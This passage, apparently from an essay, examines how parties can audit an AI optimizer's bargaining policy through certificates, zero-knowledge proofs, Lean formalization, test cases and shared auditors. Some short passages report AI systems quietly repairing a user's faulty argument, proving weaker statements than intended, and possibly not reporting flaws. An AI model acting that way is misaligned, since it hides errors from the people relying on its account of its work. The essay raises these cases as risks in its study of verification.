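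The proof protects the airlines from a wrong answer even if every server is corrupt, but it does not then protect their privacy. The software assumes that the servers follow the protocol. To save time, the servers disclose which branches the calculation takes, which reveals something about the structure of the costs. Shuffling the flights and slots beforehand hides which flights and slots are involved and adds about six seconds for 100 flights.

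Slot assignment is simpler than bargaining because it minimizes a total and has no disagreement point. Running a large AI optimizer on shared inputs would be far slower still and is probably impractical for now.

### Faithful execution versus optimality

Ismayilov's system proves that a search program carried out each step as written, whereas a proof of optimality has to cover only the final answer. On a laptop, proving one generation (one round of the search) took 1,948 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 250 generations would take more than five days. The proof for one generation was 260 bytes long and took 2.84 milliseconds to check.

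It also gives the parties a stronger guarantee. Ismayilov tested the search on standard problems with known answers, measuring the area its results dominated as a percentage of the area dominated by the true Pareto frontier. On a difficult problem called DTLZ3, ten runs of 250 generations averaged 4%, and the best reached 29%. Ismayilov did not generate proofs in this test, but every run followed the program, so valid proofs would have existed for all ten.

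The shared list can also lose good results. In the portfolio example, the ten searches privately reached an average of 98% of the area, but the shared list reached only 72%. The list held at most 100 results, and once it was full, it accepted a new one only if that result dominated an old one.

A dishonest operator could exploit the difference between proving that a solver ran faithfully and proving that its result is optimal. Each solver in Ismayilov's system may choose its own starting point and random seed. An operator that favoured A could run a similar search for the Nash solution from many starting points, then prove only a run that ended at the even split. That proof would be valid because the run followed the algorithm at every step. Requiring a proof of optimality would prevent this, and such a proof would accept the true solution even if the operator had guessed it.

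Proofs of execution are useful when the parties have agreed on a procedure rather than a result, as with a lottery draw. They may also be the best option when no practical certificate exists, but then the parties learn only that the search followed the agreed procedure.

### What the policy still reveals

Even if the proof reveals nothing, A can infer from the exact solution how B's gains from P and Q compare. A can also infer that B's gain from R is at most 1.25 times its gain from the lottery, because A's own ratio for R is 3/4 and no option may score more than 2. The proof still hides B's units of utility, but those don't affect the Nash solution.

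An outsider who sees only the lottery learns much less. If A and B swapped utilities and fallbacks, the solution would be the same lottery, so the outsider cannot tell which party prefers P. Privacy also improves with more parties. With ten, A can infer only the sum of the other nine parties' ratios for an option.

The parties could hide more by keeping the probabilities secret and including the draw in the proof. A would then see only that the draw landed on Q, and would have to rely on the proof that the draw was fair. Lorünser and colleagues built a comparable version of their proof that hides both the assignment and its total cost in a commitment. But an airline eventually has to know its slot, just as A and B have to see which policy runs.

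### Cryptography and trusted set-ups

A zero-knowledge proof adds several things to the trusted base, including the cryptography itself. The commitments in Berrang and colleagues' faster method would hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power. But a prover who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could open the same commitment to different numbers. If someone learned to solve it, B's old entry would stay secret, but B could no longer trust new proofs.

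Some systems also need a trusted set-up, which uses secret random numbers to create the public data for proofs. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several parties can run the set-up together, and it is safe if at least one destroys its part of the secret. A and B should therefore both take part, so that each has to trust only itself.

Other systems don't need this set-up, but their proofs can take longer to check. With 90 flights, Lorünser and colleagues' proof with a set-up took 65 seconds to produce and 0.4 seconds to check. Without a set-up, the most demanding part of the proof alone took 132 seconds to produce and 69 seconds to check.

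Small design choices can also undermine a proof. To save work, Berrang and colleagues combine thousands of conditions into one, multiplying each by a different power of a random number. If they used the obvious powers (0, 1, 2 and so on), a dishonest prover could cancel the error in a false condition against another term in the sum. They avoid this by choosing powers so that no three are evenly spaced.

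### Circuit bugs

Translating the checker into a circuit is probably the greatest risk. A circuit with a missing equation accepts witnesses that it should reject. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) illustrates this with a simplified circuit that should accept only the result 4 for the inputs 3 and 1 but also accepts 7.

A bug of this kind affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose Orchard system uses zero-knowledge proofs to confirm that payments are valid without revealing the amounts or the people involved. According to BlockSec (2026), a missing constraint allowed the same money to be spent more than once. The bug had been there since Orchard began in May 2022, and several audits missed it. *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that the security researcher Taylor Hornby found it on May 29, 2026 with the help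 of Claude Opus 4.8.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026) traces the bug to a value that should have been a copy of one the prover had already committed to, but the circuit never required the two to be equal. A bargaining circuit could have the same fault. Suppose it checks that A's fallback of 2 matches A's commitment, but lets the prover supply the fallback again for the inequalities. A dishonest prover could then enter 4. The even split is the Nash solution for d = (4, 2), so the proof would pass, and B would lose one unit of utility.

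Privacy makes such a bug harder to investigate afterwards. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit money, and that no cryptographic method can show whether anyone did. Parties to a bargain are better placed to investigate if they keep their entries and the random numbers behind their commitments. If someone later finds a bug, the parties can open the commitments to an auditor, who can run an ordinary checker on the original entries.

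Formal verification helps with zero-knowledge circuits as it does with ordinary checkers. After the Zcash bug, auditors built a first formal verification of Orchard's entire main circuit in Lean, which zkSecurity's *zcash orchard* describes as the most significant outcome of their one-week audit. A bargaining circuit would need a similar proof that it accepts only what the checker accepts, because a soundness proof for the checker does not cover its translation into a circuit.

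Parties can use tools that translate programs into circuits instead of writing the circuits by hand, but these tools have bugs of their own. *Lie to Me* (2026) found compilers whose circuits accepted witnesses that the original program did not permit. Ismayilov used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves the execution of ordinary programs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found a critical bug in a library for another such machine, OpenVM. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, which let a prover forge one kind of cryptographic check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security tools and 48 practitioners, concludes that current defences are useful but incomplete.

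### Publication, an auditor or a proof

| Method | Who sees the utilities | What B has to trust | If someone later finds a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the utilities | Everyone, permanently | B's own checker | Anyone can repeat the check |
| One sworn auditor | The optimizer's operator and the auditor | The auditor's honesty, security and checker | The auditor can repeat the check with the original entries |
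| Proof by the operator | The operator | The circuit, the cryptography and any set-up | The parties must open their commitments or obtain a new proof |
| Proof on shared inputs | Nobody, if the servers don't pool their shares | The same, and the servers for privacy | The same |

For a single bargain between A and B, a sworn auditor seems better than a zero-knowledge proof. The operator already sees the utilities, and A can infer most of B's preferences from the result, so a proof would add little privacy over an audit. The auditor can also run an ordinary checker, which has a much smaller trusted base. If neither party minds disclosure, publishing the utilities is even simpler.

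Proofs become more attractive with many parties or frequent decisions. Lorünser and colleagues point out that airports have to reassign slots several times an hour, and that competitors from different countries may not find an authority they all trust. An expert auditor would still be useful, because they could review the public circuit once for everyone without seeing any party's utilities.

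## How much expertise an audit takes

An expert can review a checker or a zero-knowledge circuit once for everyone, but an audit also includes work that only B can do. An audit consists of six tasks that require very different kinds of knowledge.

| Task | What B or a helper must know | Can B delegate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a checker | How to install and start a program | Yes |
| Confirm B's own entries | B's numbers, and the units and signs the format uses | Only to someone who has B's own record of them |
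| Read the checker or its soundness theorem | Programming, or the language of a proof assistant | Yes, once for each version |
| Read the problem file | The file format, and what the parties agreed | Partly, because B may notice omissions that an expert would miss |
| Judge the world model | The subject, such as power grids or hospitals | Yes, to specialists, who may disagree |
| Judge whether the utilities express what B wants | B's own priorities | No |

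None of these tasks requires B to understand the optimizer. The checker does the same arithmetic whether the lottery worth (6, 6) came from a neural network, a textbook algorithm or a lucky guess. A smaller checker is easier to read, but it doesn't shorten the problem file, improve the world model or clarify B's priorities, so most of the remaining work is understanding the problem.

Running a checker takes the least skill. De Moura announced a one-line command that rechecks a Lean proof with several kernels, running in a sandbox to keep untrusted code away from the rest of the computer. Reading a soundness theorem is harder. *LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system for working on proofs in ordinary language, notes that proof assistants are hard to learn and require far more detail than mathematicians normally write.

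B's expert can skip the proof, though. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, in theory only the proof's existence matters. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI models write the proofs, because a valid proof does not show that a statement means what its reader thinks it means.

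### What "checked in Lean" means

This division of labour had a trial in formal mathematics in 2026, when AI systems began to write proofs faster than people could read them. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

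Hales's account of Lean's reliability begins with its logic, which is type theory instead of the set theory most mathematicians learn. A 1997 paper by B. Werner shows how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. These translations are a good reason to trust the steps from a statement to its proof. But they don't establish what the statement means, and Lean's main library alone has over 100,000 definitions that a statement can use.

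In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded with four questions to ask before believing that such code proves a paper's result (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena Project, 2026). Each question has a counterpart for a bargained policy.

| Question about Lean code | Counterpart for B |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Does the problem file describe what the parties agreed to bargain over? |
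| Does the code compile? | Does the checker run to the end on a computer B trusts? |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Does the certificate prove this claim, without extra assumptions? |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Does the certificate exploit a bug in the checker? |

Computers can do most of the checking for the last three questions, and independent checkers help with kernel bugs. The first question needs a human reader. Buzzard considers it easy for a Lean expert in most cases, but about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code fail immediately because the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

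Even an expert can struggle to check a formal statement when it is long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

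That reasoning works in mathematics because a mistake in a definition often makes a difficult theorem false, and so unprovable. It fails for a bargain because the optimizer can usually certify a solution just as easily when the file contains a wrong number.

### Correct proofs of different statements

A mathematical theorem can also be provable when its statement contains mistakes. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote valid proofs of statements weaker than intended. Some statements assumed facts that should have been proved. Others relied on definitions that excluded cases the theorem was meant to cover. A bargain's file could make the same mistakes by listing the disagreement point as a given when the parties had agreed to calculate it from the status quo, or by defining policies in a way that rules out lotteries.

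*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a different kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI published the proof in two versions, a paper for human readers and a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so that theorem is weaker. The two versions also reach their estimates by different methods.

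Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that readers cannot infer from the Lean proof that the paper's intermediate steps are right. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) discusses the example and makes the same distinction. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

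This kind of mismatch matters less to B, who needs only the conclusion, than to a mathematician, who may want to reuse the intermediate steps. But the operator will probably also give the parties a plain-language summary of the policy and the world model, and a valid certificate doesn't show that the summary is accurate. If B can leave the agreement after a year according to the summary, B should check that the problem file includes that option.

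Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns arbitrary texts, so it does not show that a short agreement in a fixed format is hard to translate. But it is a reason not to let a program turn free-form wishes into a problem file that nobody reads.

### Goldbach's conjecture with 3 and 3

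In December 2026, Karazoupis deliberately built a misleading theorem to see whether it would pass, as described in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, which for 20 could be 3 and 17. Karazoupis changed one detail of the formal statement, so nobody had to prove anything that difficult.

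The detail was that subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, since natural numbers cannot be negative. The statement required the sum of the two primes minus the target to equal 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every target. For 20, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. The statement is equivalent to the trivial claim that some pair of odd primes adds up to no more than the target.

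All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true. Evaluating it at 20 exposed the problem, because it gave the pair 3 and 3, which sums to 6 instead of 20. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and that pair had the right sum only for 6.

The same kind of subtraction could remove B's protection from a bargain. Suppose the parties ask for an efficient policy that leaves nobody below the fallback, and a programmer writes the second condition as "each party's gain is at least 0", using natural numbers. A policy worth 0 to B should fail, because B's fallback is 2 and its gain is −2. But Lean evaluates the gain as 0, so the condition holds. It holds for every policy, so proving it doesn't show that nobody falls below the fallback.

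### Trying concrete cases

Kernels cannot catch these errors, but checking simple examples can. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) describes a hypothetical library in which "IsPrime" means a prime greater than 3. That library can contain a correct proof that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, even though the primes 2 and 3 do not. Buzzard gives another example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero.

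| Faulty statement | Cases that look right | Case that exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed | All positive whole numbers | 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
| "IsPrime" means a prime greater than 3 | 5, 7, 11 | 2 or 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture with natural-number subtraction | 6 | 20 |
| "Each party's gain is at least 0" with natural-number subtraction | A policy worth 6 to B | A policy worth 0 to B |

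The choice of cases matters, because someone who tried only 6 would have found nothing wrong with the Goldbach statement. Good cases to try include zero, the smallest allowed values, outcomes just below a party's fallback, and a few ordinary cases.

B can do much of this without reading any code, if the software lets B ask what the file predicts. B can check that it gets 8 if the parties adopt Q, that the checker rejects a policy that gives B less than its fallback, and that the model predicts roughly what happened last year if everyone carries on as before. B knows the right answers in advance, so it can easily recognise a wrong one. An auditor should also give the checker false claims, such as that the even split worth (7, 5) is the Nash bargaining solution, and confirm that it rejects them.

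Examples cannot show that a file is free of errors, and they rarely reveal what is missing. B would notice that the file omits Q only if it asked about Q. Each party should therefore list the options and events it cares about before opening the file, then look for each one.

### Reading a few hundred lines

Longer specifications require more than examples. One objection in the questions and answers below the early draft of the open agency architecture is that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The objector would rather rely directly on the informal ways people evaluate a plan.

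Dalrymple (davidad) replied that those informal processes are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and gave three reasons for hope about formal ones. First, the best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact. Second, code review already works at great scale. At Google, at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. Third, AI assistants could help, although Dalrymple warned that reading their output cannot replace understanding the formal description.

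The 2026 evidence on compactness is mixed. The one-page bargaining checker and the file for three policies are compact, but just stating the Hodge conjecture took 10,000 extra lines. A world model for a power grid is more likely to resemble the Hodge conjecture in this respect.

Google's experience suggests that review can work at a large scale, but its reviewers share an employer and can repair most mistakes after release, whereas A and B have opposing interests and a mistake in the disagreement point may be permanent. Reviews also go out of date. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* notes that even a complete review of one version of a library doesn't cover later updates. The parties can limit the work of reviewing updates by having software list every change since the last version they approved.

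A side-by-side layout makes the reading easier. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, shows each original statement next to its Lean version and warns that people must still check that the two match. *AIProver* (2026) tells its AI agent to look up the library's definition of each named property and use it only if it exactly matches the property in the text. B's auditor can check the parties' agreement the same way, clause by clause. For "no party ends up worse off", the auditor would look up how the file defines "party", "ends up" and "worse off".

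Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications, which supports the objector's account of the problem but not the proposed solution. Ammann's May 2026 thesis treats auditing specifications as a research problem in its own right, and the Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools that point reviewers to edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Whether people perform the checks

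Any party could confirm its own entries, since this takes no technical skill, but experiments with voting machines suggest that many would not. A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen computer that prints a paper ballot, which the voter can read before a scanner counts it. If malware changes a vote on the printout, only the voter can tell. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, argue that recounting paper ballots gives no assurance unless the ballots record what the voters chose. Likewise, rechecking a certificate gives no assurance if B's utilities are wrong in the file.

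Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines to change one of the 13 races on every printed ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy the machines were to use.

| Help given | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker about the error |
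|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A spoken instruction before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question after printing about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
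| The same list, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

After the reminder, almost everyone glanced at the paper, but only one in six reported the error. Participants who noticed the change took about two minutes between printing and submitting the ballot, compared with 43 seconds for the others. Five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey wondered whether they had made the mistake themselves. The groups were small, and only the last combination raised reporting by a statistically significant amount.

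Later work separates ability from effort. In a mock election with 108 participants and altered ballots, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) found that most voters can detect changes but most don't check (*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*). In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum and colleagues (2022) required participants to compare their ballots with the list they had used to vote. Participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests, regardless of ballot length or where the changes were.

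In *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, Appel reports a field study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks at a real polling place. Half of the voters did not inspect their ballots, and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. When the researchers showed voters a blank copy of the ballot they had just cast, most failed to notice wrong or missing contests. B could just as easily fail to notice that a policy is missing from a problem file.

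Even a fairly low detection rate can protect an election, because an attacker has to alter many ballots. Bernhard and colleagues consider a race with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. An attacker who changes the outcome causes about 20 complaints per polling place if voters correct 80% of altered ballots, and about one if they correct 20%. A bargain has no such margin, and B may have only one chance to notice an altered entry.

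The parties should therefore make the comparison compulsory. Before B can approve the file, the software could ask B to re-enter its utilities and fallback from its own written record, without showing the file's values, and report any difference. The written record would also show whether B made the mistake itself. People negotiating over a valuable policy may well be more careful than library visitors in a mock election, but the parties don't need to rely on that.

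### Whether the numbers express what B wants

B can confirm that the file contains the numbers it submitted and still get the wrong policy, if those numbers misstate its preferences. Utilities have to express attitudes to risk as well as an order of preference, because the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. B's entries of 2 for P, 5 for R and 8 for Q imply that B would be equally happy with R and with a coin toss between P and Q.

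B can say whether that is true without any mathematics. Suppose B would refuse the coin toss, because P would nearly ruin B, and would give up R only if Q had a probability of at least 11/12. R's utility should then be 1/12 × 2 + 11/12 × 8 = 7.5. With this corrected entry, the Nash solution picks P with probability 1/5 and R with probability 4/5, which is worth 6 to A and 6.4 to B. The original lottery over P and Q is worth 6 to each, so the wrong entry for R would leave B 0.4 worse off even though the certificate is valid.

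An expert can help by asking such questions and pointing out contradictions in the answers. Ammann's thesis includes tools for this, for cases where people only partly know their own goals or struggle to put them into words. But only B can answer the questions. If B is a city or a company, its members may disagree on the answers, and they have to settle this before B signs.

### One auditor for everyone

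Checking a certificate is much easier to share. If the file is public, one competent and honest auditor can protect all the parties from a false certificate, because anyone can recheck the line that the auditor rejects. The parties need to rely on the auditor's reputation only when the auditor accepts a certificate, since the auditor may have overlooked an error or kept quiet about it.

Mathematicians already share checkers in this way. Breitner recounts that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people rushed to check it with con-leche, the verified kernel he had just created, and few of them needed to understand how it works. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls belief in a Lean result an appeal to authority and no substitute for studying the proof. That is a serious objection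 for someone who wants to understand a theorem. But B wants to avoid being cheated, and for that purpose B can rely on an authority if B can choose it and others can contradict it.

When each party can rely on someone else's audit, each is tempted not to pay for one, and adding parties can make it more likely that nobody audits. Suppose an audit costs 1, each party expects to lose 10 if nobody audits, and all parties reason alike. A party does equally well by auditing or skipping when the probability that no other party audits is 1/10. With two parties, each skips the audit 10% of the time, and both skip it 1% of the time. With ten parties, each skips it about 77% of the time, and the chance that nobody audits rises to about 8%.

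The parties can avoid this by naming an auditor in advance and sharing the fee. If the auditor were paid only for finding false certificates, it would earn nothing while the optimizer was honest and might eventually stop looking. The parties could occasionally send the auditor a certificate they know to be false, such as one for the even split, and withhold the fee if the auditor accepts it.

Stakeholders can also hire several auditors and settle any dispute with little computation. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum call this refereed delegation. A client with little computing power gives the same calculation to several servers and gets the right result as long as at least one is honest, even if the client doesn't know which. If two servers disagree, a referee asks both for their results at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the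 first. The referee repeats this until the dispute is narrowed to one step, then recomputes only that step. Thirteen rounds are enough for a check with 5,400 multiplications, because 2^13 is 8,192.

The search adds little to the bargaining checker, because each line of a certificate can be checked separately. The method is more useful for long calculations in which each step depends on the last, such as expanding a compact world model into a full table of states. If all the servers collude, they can still deceive the referee, so each party should choose one server.

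A referee cannot settle every dispute by recomputing a multiplication. If A's engineer puts the accident risk at 10% and B's puts it at 2%, for example, the parties have to weigh the evidence, agree on a range, or test whether the policy stays acceptable under both figures.

Voting researchers disagree over how much officials can do on voters' behalf. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (Wallach, 2019) considers how administrators could audit the machines to keep them both convenient for voters and secure. In response to such proposals, Bernhard and colleagues argue that testing before or during an election cannot rule out misprinted ballots. An auditor of a bargain faces the same limit. The auditor can test the software that records B's entries, but has to ask B what the entries should be.

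### AI assistants for auditors

An AI model can read a long problem file quickly and explain it to someone who has never seen a formal language. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now formally verify their own papers, which until recently took a specialist. Reading is easier for these models than formalizing proofs. When Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra about the estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes.

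That example is encouraging because the model exposed a flaw in its own maker's work. But the researchers already suspected the mismatch and told the model which lemma to examine, whereas B may not know where to look.

Bastounis and colleagues also gave the same model a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which confused the roots 1 and −1, and asked for a Lean version of that argument. The model instead returned a valid proof using the correct roots, which hid the error. *LeanSide* warns that systems should not silently change or repair what a user meant. If B describes its preferences inconsistently, a helpful assistant might turn them into a consistent table of utilities, and B would not learn that it had to make a choice.

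AI readers have also caught overstatements that kernels cannot detect. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applies Buzzard's four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files. AI agents then compared every claim on the site with the formal statements, and the site had to correct 13 claims that went further than the proofs. The test was small, the site was checking its own work, and the results do not show how many errors the agents missed.

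The optimizer's developer should not supply B's only assistant. If the developer is dishonest, the assistant may not report a flaw, and even with an honest developer, the assistant may make the same mistakes as the optimizer. B can ask assistants from several developers, and needs only one of them to find the error.

B should ask an assistant for evidence B can check, such as an option that fails the test for the Nash solution, rather than for an opinion on whether the policy is fair. For the even split, a good assistant would name Q, and B could confirm by hand that Q exceeds the limit. If an assistant invents a counterexample, B loses some time but will discover the error when checking it.

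### Parties of unequal means

Access to computers is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a poor party. Checking a bargaining certificate for 20 states takes a few thousand multiplications, which any phone can do. Certificates for much larger models may need more computing power than a party has, and large formal proofs can also take a lot of computing power to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. B should not have to borrow a computer from the optimizer's operator.

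Writing a checker is also feasible. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, says that building a new checker for Lean takes more than an afternoon but is achievable for "citizen scientists", and a bargaining checker is far shorter than one for Lean.

The cost of expertise is harder to equalize. Suppose A's engineers write a world model of 10,000 lines and B has to review it. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 100 hours and would also have to know the subject. A could pay for several such reviews, while B might approve the file unread. A wealthy party could benefit from complexity, because every additional line makes it harder to find an assumption that favours that party.

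The parties can reduce this advantage in the rules they agree on before bargaining. They could pay for all audits from a common fund, to which each contributes according to its means, and let each party choose its own auditor. They could also limit the problem file to what the poorest party's auditor can read in the time allowed, and require whoever proposes an addition to explain it in plain language and supply test cases. A shorter model leaves out detail, so the parties may miss a better policy, but B may lose less that way than by signing a model it cannot read.
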